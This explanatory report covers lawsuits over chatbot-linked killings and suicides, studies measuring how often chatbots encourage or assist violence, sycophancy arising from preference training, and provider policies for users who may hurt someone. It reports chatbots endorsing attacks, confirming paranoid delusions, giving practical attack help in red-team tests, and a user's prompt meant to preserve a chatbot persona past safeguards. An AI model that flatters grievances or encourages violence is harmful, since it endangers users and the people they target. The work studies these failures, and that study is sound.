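Gavalas's father sued in federal court in California in March 2026, seeking damages and a court order requiring suicide-related safety features. As of April, the first case management conference was scheduled for June 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. The court does not appear to have ruled on his claims since then.

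In the Texas case, the mother of a 17-year-old with autism sued Character Technologies and Google in December 2024. His parents had limited his screen time, and she alleged that a Character.AI chatbot told him it was not surprised when it read about children killing their parents after years of abuse. He did not kill anyone, but she alleged that he had become violent toward his parents. The remark would count as encouragement, even without an instruction, because it presented killing one's parents as an understandable response to a grievance like his.

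The companies reportedly agreed to settle this case and several others in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the settlement filings contained no admission of liability. The dispute therefore ended without a decision on whether a provider is responsible for encouraging a child to act against his parents.

In the North Carolina suit, reported in November 2026, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT strengthened a woman's false beliefs that her husband was mistreating her and meant to leave her penniless in a divorce, and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it, according to Law360. If both allegations are true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that she was already inclined to kill, because much of her motive, as well as the plan, would have come from the conversation. The case is too new for a ruling on liability.

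### Suits by the states

The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated their suits and share outside lawyers, but each filed in their own state's courts. With Florida's June suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, as Bernard and Hendrix point out.

They mainly accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. They cite the age ratings it chose for its app, its earlier nonprofit status and an unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research. They also say that whistleblowers had made the dangers known.

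Consumer protection laws usually let a state seek penalties for misleading statements without proving that the statements caused a particular injury. OpenAI therefore could not defeat the main claim by showing that one user had decided on violence before he opened ChatGPT. It could still argue that its statements were true, or too vague to mislead anyone.

These suits are less useful to victims' families, because civil penalties normally go to the state. But any internal documents about testing that become public could help families prove negligence. The suits could also lead to court orders that change how ChatGPT responds to other users.

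### The defense in the Raine case

OpenAI has pointed to a user's earlier state of mind most clearly in a suicide case. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that ChatGPT coached him to take his own life. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It cited his statements to the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

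This is a legitimate argument about factual cause, but a risk factor is only a reason to think an outcome was more likely. Many people have suicidal thoughts for years and survive, so his history alone can't show that he would have died when he did.

The 100 referrals help OpenAI because they suggest that its safeguards were working to some extent and that one more suggestion to seek help would probably not have saved him. His parents can answer that a referral means little if the chatbot discusses suicide with him in the next message. The proper comparison is with a chatbot that responded safely throughout, and the failure of mixed messages does not show that consistently safe ones would have failed.

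Soelberg's case shows how the defense might work after a killing. His mental health had been declining since 2018, according to Hagens Berman, and his own estate's complaint describes the delusional world ChatGPT created as one he "was more than ready to believe". OpenAI will surely quote that line. But being ready to believe in a conspiracy is different from being inclined to kill one's mother, and no public evidence shows that Soelberg wanted to harm her before he began using ChatGPT. A court should ask exactly what the user was already inclined to do, because a history of paranoia, heavy drinking or suicide attempts does not amount to a plan to commit murder.

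### When the provider knows that the user is vulnerable

Families can also cite the user's history against the provider, because a defendant who knows that someone is vulnerable may have to take more care. The classic English case is *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951). Paris, a garage worker, was blind in one eye, and his employer knew it. He was hammering a bolt when a chip of metal flew into his good eye and left him completely blind. The House of Lords held that the employer should have considered his condition when deciding whether to give him goggles, even if it did not have to give them to workers with two good eyes.

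A reply that is harmless to most users may be careless when the user has described suicidal thoughts or a plan to kill someone. OpenAI's evidence of Raine's history comes largely from what he told ChatGPT, so his parents can use the same messages to show that the company had notice of the risk. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

In a negligence case, a company is responsible for risks it should have discovered as well as those it knew about, so OpenAI would have only a partial defense if it said that no employee had read the messages. A provider that advertises its model's ability to remember users and adapt to them will struggle to persuade a jury that it couldn't have noticed repeated talk of suicide. Its position is better if the warning signs were outside the chat, for example in police or medical records it never saw.

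Paris's case is a better comparison than the "eggshell skull" rule, which people sometimes cite to make this point, because the case concerns how careful the defendant should have been. Under the eggshell skull rule, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the full injury, even if the defendant knew nothing of the weakness. That rule mainly concerns the extent of the damages, and the plaintiff must first establish that the defendant is liable.

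The vulnerability also has to be relevant to the harm. Messages about suicide give a provider notice that a user may hurt himself, but they are weaker evidence that he may attack his mother. Seeborg's distinction between the two risks could help OpenAI. But the company would struggle to argue both that Soelberg's paranoia made the killing inevitable and that nobody could have foreseen violence from a man with such beliefs. It could respond that most paranoid people never attack anyone, and that this killing looks likely only in hindsight. That is reasonable, but it undermines any claim that he would have killed her without ChatGPT.

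### Dividing the damages

Under comparative fault, which divides damages by percentage, the user's inclination to act can reduce what the provider pays even if it does not defeat the claim. The size of the reduction depends on the state.

In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), an attacker injured a man in the parking lot of a California bar. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim. Under California law, each defendant pays only its own share of noneconomic damages, such as those for pain or the loss of a loved one's company. The appeals court held that the bar could use this rule even though the attacker had acted deliberately. But the victim can recover all economic damages, such as lost income, from any defendant at fault.

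Florida's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after a gunman shot a customer in a store's parking lot. It refused to let the businesses responsible for security shift part of the damages onto the gunman, because their duty was to protect customers from that kind of crime. Florida's legislature reversed this rule for property owners in 2023. But the plaintiffs in the university shooting cases are not suing OpenAI as a property owner, so they can argue that the older rule still applies.

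The difference could amount to millions of dollars. Suppose a killing causes $200,000 in economic damages and $5 million in noneconomic damages, and a jury assigns 80% of the fault to the killer and 20% to the provider.

| Rule | What the provider can be made to pay |
|---|---|
| California | $1.2 million |
| Florida, if the jury divides fault with the killer | $1.04 million |
| Florida, if the 1997 rule applies | $5.2 million |

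The percentages of fault may not match moral blame. Civil law generally holds mentally ill adults to the same standard as everyone else when they injure others. A jury could therefore assign most of the fault for Adams's death to Soelberg even if he was too ill to deserve much blame. Under California's rule, that would reduce the noneconomic damages her family could recover from OpenAI.

In the federal suit, Soelberg's estate is the plaintiff, so his share of the fault would reduce what it could recover. If a California jury found him 60% at fault for his death, the estate would receive 40% of the damages. In Florida, a plaintiff who is more than 50% at fault for his own injury generally recovers nothing in a negligence case.

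Some courts do not reduce damages when the defendant's job was to protect the injured person from himself. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a hospital patient known to be suicidal jumped from a window and survived. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the staff could not blame her for the act they had a duty to prevent. Soelberg's estate could argue that OpenAI owed him similar protection, but a hospital has custody of its patients and agrees to treat them, while OpenAI had agreed only to provide a chatbot.

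## How often do models encourage violence, and why?

In tests with simulated users, mainstream chatbots encouraged violence or extremism in roughly 1 to 3% of replies. They far more often gave practical help or accepted a hostile belief without objecting. A study of real conversations from a small group of users with delusions gives two different figures for the rate of encouragement, 17% and 33%.

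### Tests of practical help

In November and December 2025, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots they tested, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. The 18 scenarios covered school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. In each scenario, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, the researchers sent two messages suggesting that the user had violence in mind and two more asking for help. They ran each scenario twice and collected 720 replies, or 72 per chatbot.

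The chatbots gave usable help in about 75% of replies and discouraged the user in 12%, Engadget reports. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its replies, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Claude therefore gave most of the discouraging replies in the test, and the other nine chatbots discouraged the user in only about 5% of theirs on average. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 replies (68%), so it seems to have discouraged the user at least a few times without refusing.

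Encouragement was much rarer. The researchers counted seven cases, about 1% of all replies. All seven came from Character.AI and made up about 10% of its replies. The count is probably too low. DeepSeek ended one conversation by wishing the supposed attacker "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which also sounds like encouragement. The test also gave the chatbots few chances to approve of an attack, because the last two messages asked how to carry one out, not whether it was a good idea. It might have missed a chatbot that would have called the plan wise, as Sarai did with Chail.

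IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* dates the results to March 11, 2026. Gizmodo reported that Meta and Microsoft then said they had made fixes, and that Google and OpenAI said they had already moved to newer models. Nobody appears to have rerun the same prompts on models from late 2026.

Other tests of practical help also found large differences between systems. Tech Against Terrorism built a benchmark of terrorism-related requests and reports that about a third of replies from 27 models gave a would-be attacker usable help. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to get four companies' chatbots to produce several kinds of harmful content and succeeded in 2% to 67% of attempts, depending on the system.

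Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, tested ten widely used models on 5,747 requests based on Chinese and American court judgments. The requests covered 269 types of offense, most of them far less serious than murder. Another model scored the answers, and people checked its scores. GPT-4o avoided helping in only 57% of cases, though the models were generally less willing to help with overtly violent crimes than with offenses such as illegal gambling.

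The same study also scored whether a model gave the user a responsible warning or some guidance, which often had little to do with whether it refused. On the American requests, Llama 3.1 had the best safety score, avoiding assistance 85% of the time, but it offered a warning or guidance only 1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided assistance 67% of the time and offered a warning or guidance 60% of the time. A bare refusal withholds help with the user's plan but doesn't address the reasons for it, so a model can do well on tests of practical help without doing anything to dissuade the user.

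### How models answer a user who wants to act

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) came closer to measuring encouragement itself. Two analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held parallel conversations of up to ten messages with ten chatbots. They played users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. Some were only curious, some were convinced, and some wanted to act on their beliefs. The analysts sorted all 1,800 replies by type and scored each for risk from one to five.

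The users who wanted to act most resemble a user who is already inclined toward violence. The nine mainstream chatbots answered them as follows.

| Type of reply | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user or set limits | 300 | 56% |
| Gave counterarguments without taking a side | 71 | 13% |
| Avoided the subject or refused to continue | 55 | 10% |
| Accepted the user's view without challenge | 107 | 20% |
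| Encouraged or escalated | 7 | 1% |

For every reply that encouraged such a user, about 15 accepted what he believed without encouraging him. The invented chatbot that told a man his anger made complete sense would fall between these two groups. The chatbots challenged 53% of messages from curious users and 56% from users who wanted to act, so they were not noticeably firmer when the danger was greater.

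The study's tables show 25 encouraging replies from mainstream chatbots across all three kinds of user, but its text gives 48, which may include replies in which encouragement was only a secondary feature. The rate is therefore either 1.5% or 3%, depending on the count. The researchers counted encouragement of extremist beliefs as well as of action, and the most common harm in the riskier replies was support for a conspiracy theory, so neither rate measures how often chatbots approved of murder.

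The tenth chatbot, Arya, was made by Gab, a social media platform popular with the far right. It encouraged or escalated in 76% of its replies, often adding extremist ideas that the analyst had not mentioned. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's design probably matters more than what the user types. That seems right for Arya, and it weakens any claim by a provider that users alone determine what a chatbot says.

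Differences among the mainstream chatbots were smaller but still substantial. Each chatbot gave 180 replies. Nomi, a companion app, gave 22 that scored four or five for risk, Gemini 3 gave 14, and ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none. Having none in 180 is reassuring, but the true failure rate could still be more than 1%, and a popular chatbot could produce a great many bad replies at that rate.

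Researchers also disagree about when sympathy for a grievance becomes encouragement. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviews Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which has tested 11 chatbots on whether they escalate a user's grievances. Reviewers differed so much about what counts as harm that the foundation needs only a majority of its judges to fail a chatbot on a conversation. Any measured rate of encouragement depends partly on scoring choices like this one.

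### Simulated users who keep getting worse

A ten-message conversation is short compared with the months Soelberg spent talking to ChatGPT. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice list the lack of long conversations as one of the main gaps in earlier testing.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* tried to reproduce a user's gradual decline. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn 18 reported cases, three of them involving homicide, into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. In one, a teenager complains about limits on his devices and begins to talk about removing obstacles. In another, an adult believes his neighbors are a threat. Four models (GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Euryale) then took part in 8,640 conversations, a sixth of them about homicide.

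Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated 53% of the replies as making harm less likely, 10% as making no difference and 37% as making harm more likely. The 37% includes replies about anorexia, addiction, depression, psychosis and suicide as well as homicide, so it does not measure how often models encourage violence.

The study has other limitations. The judging model saw a description of the scenario but not the earlier messages, so it could misread a reply that made sense in context. The simulated users followed a clinical model of decline and apparently got worse even after a good reply, so the study can't show whether good replies would have stopped the decline. GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios it was later tested on, and a smaller version of it did the grading.

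### Real conversations with deluded users

Logs from real users avoid the problems of simulation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported, or whose families had reported, psychological harm from using a chatbot. All 19 logs showed signs of delusion. Most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o, the model that Soelberg used.

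A language model searched the logs for 28 kinds of statement. It flagged 133 user messages as expressing violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed 82, which shows that automated counts can be quite unreliable when the subject is rare.

After these messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases and discouraged violence in only 16.7%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases. Providers have faced years of pressure over suicide, and the gap may reflect more effort on suicide than on violence.

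The study reports inconsistent rates for how often the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence. A figure caption gives 33.3%, but the main text gives 17%. Moore and colleagues repeat the higher number in the project's summary. Even if 33.3% is correct, the chatbot neither encouraged nor discouraged violence in at least half the cases. The 33.3% also includes practical guidance, so the rate for verbal approval alone would be lower.

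In one fairly clear example of encouragement, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot told him to delay the attack but also endorsed it, saying he should try to bring her back first and, if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, "do it with her beside you".

These percentages describe people chosen because something had gone wrong. Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The study had no comparison group of users who voiced violent thoughts and came to no harm, and the 82 messages could come mostly from a few people. Moore, the lead author, called such conversations "edge cases" even within this group, according to Futurism. The study therefore shows that a widely used model sometimes encouraged violent thoughts in people who were already deluded,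 but not how often this happens to users in general.

### Why training rewards agreement

To train a chatbot on ratings, providers commonly show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the score that the chatbot learns to maximize. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with its users, a tendency called sycophancy.

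*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined human ratings that Anthropic had collected and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply a person would choose. Both people and the models trained on their choices sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

Even a slight preference among raters for agreeable replies can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Suppose they choose the agreeable reply in 55 of every 100 comparisons. The standard method converts this into a score difference of about 0.2, the natural logarithm of 55/45. If training fully optimizes the score, it multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β), where β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behavior. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about sevenfold. A model that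 agreed half the time before training would then agree about 88% of the time.

Models probably learn from thousands of harmless exchanges to take the user's side, and then do the same for a user with a grudge. They are less likely to learn to encourage violence directly, since few raters would choose a reply that praised murder. This explanation is an inference, but it is supported by what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI later explained that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It said the updated model not only flattered users but also fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

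OpenAI also admitted that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off. It released the update anyway because other tests and user trials looked good, and it had no specific test for sycophancy.

More safety training does not automatically solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained models on several widely used safety datasets, then repeated part of their test. Training on example answers made the models less safe with several of the datasets, and training on pairs of better and worse answers brought only limited improvement.

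### How a character's loyalties take over

Companion apps can also lead a model to agree with the user because they have it play a character. The model tries to produce what that character would plausibly say, and a devoted girlfriend or loyal friend would plausibly take the user's side. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande et al., 2023) found that telling an early version of ChatGPT to speak as certain people made its output up to six times as toxic.

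In the CCDH test, Character.AI was playing Gojo Satoru, an anime hero with supernatural fighting techniques. When the user asked how to punish a health insurance executive, the chatbot told them to find the man and "use your technique", and added that someone without a technique could use a gun. Although the technique is part of the story, the suggestion to use a gun would make sense to a real attacker.

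Companions also did worse in the tests by Dukić and colleagues. About 6% of their replies scored four or five for risk, compared with 2% for the mainstream general-purpose chatbots. Nomi accepted the user's view without challenge in 49% of its replies and Replika in 42%, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok each did so in 7% or less.

The comparison between companions and general-purpose chatbots was not quite fair. The analysts had set up the companions as loyal, edgy, nonjudgmental friends, and they do not report giving the general-purpose chatbots any such character. The companions' higher scores may therefore reflect these instructions more than the underlying models. This is a weak excuse for providers of companion apps, who invite users to create that kind of friend.

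### Long conversations and memory

A model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far. If a user has spent two hours describing his partner as a thief, and the model has agreed with him ten times, the most natural continuation is to agree again. To object, the model would have to contradict both the user and its own earlier replies.

Dukić and colleagues found that the average risk score of mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. After a reply that accepted the user's view without challenge, the next reply did the same 39% of the time, about twice the overall rate. This is partly because Nomi and Replika accepted most of what users said throughout. The analysts could also choose their own follow-up messages, and they pressed hardest where a chatbot had already shown a weakness, so harder questions may explain part of the rise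 in risk.

Other evidence also suggests that models can behave differently in long conversations. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models gave substantially different answers, for instance to a moral dilemma, after ten rounds of discussion. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

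This pressure can carry over into a new conversation, because many chatbots store information about their users and add it to later conversations. If a chatbot has stored that a user's neighbors are watching him, the next conversation begins with that as a fact. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) measured how context affects agreement, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, including a rise of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these people was known to be deluded, so the study doesn't show that memory sustains a psychosis.

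Users can also carry a delusion from one conversation to the next themselves. One participant in the Stanford-led study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The participant pasted the message into a series of new conversations, revising it along the way, until the chatbot claimed that the participant had built a kind of consciousness. Switching off the memory feature would not have prevented this.

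### Do the words change what people do?

All these studies measure what chatbots write. The best evidence on whether the words make a difference comes from experiments on persuasion.

There is good evidence that a chatbot can change the beliefs of people whose minds seem made up. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

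*Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) studied 2,724 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. It reported that GPT-4o could raise their belief in the theory about as effectively as it could lower it. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase.

Applying either result to someone like Soelberg is risky. Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence, so a correction that works on an ordinary believer may fail on a deluded one. Confirmation might strengthen a delusion more than it strengthened the beliefs of people in the experiment, or it might add nothing because the deluded person is already certain.

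An experiment on personal quarrels is closer to the case of the man with the grudge. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, which shows that user ratings can reward harmful behavior. However, the researchers measured intentions, and refusing to apologize is very different from committing assault.

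Leib and colleagues measured actual behavior in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024). People rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Those who first read AI-written advice that promoted lying lied more, even when they knew an AI had written it. Advice to be honest did not make people more honest. If the same held for violence, a chatbot's approval would increase the danger but its objections would do little to reduce it, which would weaken a family's argument that a careful chatbot could have dissuaded the killer. But only a small sum of money was at stake and nobody got hurt. People may lie about a die roll mainly because they are glad of an excuse, while most people would need far more than an excuse to kill.

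No experiment has measured violence, partly because violence is rare. If one user in 10,000 would attack someone during a year and encouragement doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 700 in each group would be enough if they recruited only people who had announced a plan, and if encouragement raised the chance of an attack from 10% to 15%, as in the earlier invented example. But no ethics committee would let researchers encourage half of those people to go ahead.

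Chat logs cannot show whether a chatbot's approval pushes a user toward violence. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but they point out that such messages could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. Similarly, a user who is moving toward an attack will probably say more violent things, and so give the chatbot more to approve of, even if its approval has no effect on him.

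Researchers could ethically run the opposite experiment, in which some users who mention violence get the chatbot's usual replies and others get firmer objections. Providers already compare versions of their models on live users. The researchers would still need to find out what those users did afterwards, which chat logs show only if users return and mention it.

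## How should a model answer a user who may hurt someone?

An at-risk user is one whose messages or condition suggest a raised chance of harming someone. No study has shown which replies make such a user less likely to attack, but providers still have to decide how their models answer. The law rules out some replies, and research on threats and anger helps providers choose among the rest.

### What the law requires and what ethics adds

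A model has no legal duties, so the law applies to its provider, which must design the model with reasonable care.

| What the model should do | Support in law | Support in ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve of the violence | Strong: a person who did this intentionally could be an accomplice, and a provider could be negligent | Approval is wrong even if it changes nothing |
| Give no practical help with it | Strong: help can cause a particular death even after the user has decided to kill | The same |
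| Stop treating a plan as fiction once there are signs that it is real | Fairly strong: the signs make the harm foreseeable | The possible victim never agreed to the game |
| Never confirm a false belief that someone is persecuting the user | Fairly strong in negligence, weak in criminal law, which usually requires intention | It also harms the user |
| Take more care as signs of vulnerability build up | Fairly strong: *Paris v Stepney* requires more care toward people known to be vulnerable | The same |
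| Object, try to dissuade the user and suggest people who can help | Weak if the model did nothing to create the danger | This is the main support |

The last row has a weak legal basis because English-speaking countries generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger. France and Germany punish people who fail to help someone in danger when they could safely do so, but those laws apply to people, not software.

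A provider whose model has spent weeks encouraging a man's grievance, though, has helped create the danger, so its position is not quite that of a stranger. Judge Moniz found that Michelle Carter owed Conrad Roy help because she had helped create the danger he was in. A model that has already approved of a plan should therefore explicitly withdraw its approval, not just change its tone. The ethical argument matters most when a user announces a plan in his first message. Objecting at that point takes almost no effort, and a decent person would do it.

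### What providers' rules say

OpenAI's public Model Spec (2025) sets out detailed rules for how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version bans encouraging or helping with illegal acts. Neither users nor companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can switch the ban off, so it also applies to companion characters. Once a user reveals an illegal purpose, the model must withhold even information it would otherwise give.

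For one sample message, "I want to shoot someone," the document recommends suggesting that the user talk to a trusted person or get professional support. The document treats a bare refusal as a minor fault and advice on getting a gun as a violation. The recommended reply is calm but rather weak, because the model never tells the user not to shoot anyone or asks whether he means it.

Under the 2025 rules, the model should respond to a deluded user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief". In the examples, a user thinks newscasters can read his thoughts. If he seems untroubled, the model asks about times when the newscasters' words didn't match his thoughts, and if he is distressed, it suggests talking to a clinician or someone he trusts. That user can't easily get to the newscasters, but Soelberg lived with the mother he thought was plotting against him. When the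 supposed persecutor is a relative or neighbor, waiting for signs of distress before suggesting help seems too slow.

OpenAI replaced this version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes guidance organized around five values, including minimizing harm. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most basic prohibitions unchanged. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The older example about shooting someone has the same flaw, since offering the user a gun is obviously wrong.

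OpenAI's usage policies prohibit threats, terrorism and violence, and the company bans users who break them. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says ChatGPT should also notice warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation or across several. In that post, OpenAI promises de-escalation and support for users at risk of self-harm, but mostly describes refusals and bans for users planning violence. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, it also promised to emphasize de-escalation for users "pursuing prohibited behavior".

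Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules. In one of its examples, a user asks how to whittle a knife, and Claude should explain. If the user says he wants the knife to kill his sister, Claude should refuse and can address the threat. It may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if he says he was joking. The document compares Claude in role-play to an actor whose own values stay the same in every part. *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes a firmer rule, under which Claude must always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when human life is at risk.

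The companion app Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025. It also displays a notice in its chats that what characters say is fiction. The notice may keep some users from believing a character, but it doesn't prevent the character from treating a user's real plan as part of the story.

### What threat assessors look for

Police forces, schools and employers use threat assessment to judge whether someone who has worried other people is moving toward violence. It relies on the distinction between making a threat and posing one. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil, who studied 83 people who had attacked or tried to approach prominent Americans with lethal intent, found that fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. Attackers more often tell someone else. A later US government study of 37 school attacks found that in about four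 out of five cases, at least one other person had known the attacker was considering or planning the attack. People considering an attack may now tell a chatbot, as Sarai's user did.

Assessors therefore ask about a person's whole situation:

- **Grievance:** what injustice he thinks he has suffered, and whether he still sees a peaceful way to put it right.
- **Target:** whether his anger has settled on a particular person or place.
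- **Means:** whether he has a weapon or is trying to get one, and whether he can reach the target.
- **Timing:** whether he has set a date, or something coming up could push him to act.
- **Protective ties:** whether he has anyone he trusts, and anything he would hate to lose.

The man who plans to kill his former business partner has a grievance, a target and a date. His remark that nobody will do anything about the lost savings is also worrying. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy and his colleagues list "last resort" thinking, the sense that violence is the only option left, among the warning behaviors that may precede an attack.

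Most threats turn out to be much less serious than they sound. Dewey Cornell and colleagues tested a threat assessment method in Virginia schools, where staff resolved about 70% of 188 student threats as transient, meaning the student spoke in anger or as a joke and had no lasting intention to hurt anyone. Staff determined this by talking to the students, which a model can do only by asking the user questions.

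OpenAI's 2025 rules seem to discourage asking about violent intent, because they forbid asking users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That is sensible for a request such as the geometry question, where a dishonest user would lie. But the rule shouldn't stop a model from asking a man who says he wants to shoot someone whether he has thought about doing it, because the purpose is to help him and protect the other person. Research on suicide has found that asking about it doesn't make people more suicidal, but there is no comparable evidence on asking about violence.

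Clinicians generally advise against both agreeing with a delusion and arguing about it. They acknowledge the fear, say they see things differently, and turn to what the person might do. Jeremy Coid and colleagues studied 458 people in East London with a first episode of psychosis and found that delusions were linked to violence largely through the anger they caused. If that holds more widely, a reply that calms the deluded man who thinks his partner is poisoning his water could reduce the danger even if he goes on believing it.

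### Comparing six responses

A flat refusal keeps practical help from the user and is easy for a provider to test, but the user may conclude that the model, like other people, won't listen. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues asked 480 people to judge chatbot replies to a range of requests. Giving general information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Few of the participants were probably planning violence, so the study shows how refusals annoy people but not how they affect someone dangerous.

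OpenAI has trained recent models to give this sort of safe partial help, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that the remaining mistakes were less severe. The method works well when the user's purpose is unclear. It is a poor fit for someone who has announced a killing, because even general information about finding people may help him do it. To help him safely, the model has to help with something else. It can refuse to look for the partner's address and offer to work out what a fraud complaint would need.

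Disagreeing openly is the clearest way for a model to avoid seeming to approve. The best evidence that this can work is Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiment on conspiracy theories, but its participants were not planning an attack. People who feel lectured may also stop listening. That risk is smaller if the model criticizes the act and not the man's character. It can tell him that killing his partner would be terribly wrong without calling him a bad person for thinking of it.

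De-escalation means trying to slow the person down, lower his anger and remind him of other options. Evidence from Chicago is encouraging. Sara Heller and colleagues tested a program there that taught teenage boys to stop and reconsider their first reaction to a conflict, and arrests for violent crime fell by 45 to 50% while it ran. But the program consisted of many meetings with a trained adult whom the boys knew. A 2017 Cochrane review of de-escalation for people whose aggression comes from psychosis found no randomized trials. A model that responds with calm sympathy can also start agreeing with the user, especially over a long conversation, so it has to keep repeating that it opposes the violence.

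Referring the user to other people may bring in someone who can visit, notice a change of mood or take away a weapon. It works only if the user follows it up, and referrals can easily become routine. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. A generic suicide hotline is also an odd suggestion for a man who wants to kill someone else. More specific services sometimes exist, such as Britain's Respect Phoneline, which takes calls from people worried about their own abusive behavior toward a partner. Suggesting that the user talk to someone he has already mentioned, such as a sister, may be better than giving him any phone number.

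The last option is to end the chat. OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to do this automatically when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may also pause the account after several such chats. Ending the chat stops the model from making things worse, which is an advantage when a model tends to give in after hours of pressure.

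It also cuts off a man who may be talking to nobody else. The 2025 Model Spec told models never to quit a conversation about mental health. Many people planning violence are also suicidal, so it is hard to see how both policies could apply to the same man. Anthropic made the opposite choice in August 2025, when it let some Claude models end abusive conversations but told them not to if the user might be about to harm himself or someone else.

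A user who is cut off can open another account or turn to a competitor. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after OpenAI closed the first, and 512 Pixels' *Sam Altman Apologizes to British Columbia Community* reports that OpenAI's customer service has encouraged users to do this after a deactivation. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests, several competitors nearly always helped. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that two extreme communities became less active on their new websites after Reddit removed them, but that one also became more hostile. If the same happens with chatbots, closing accounts would reduce the number of dangerous conversations but make some of the remaining ones worse.

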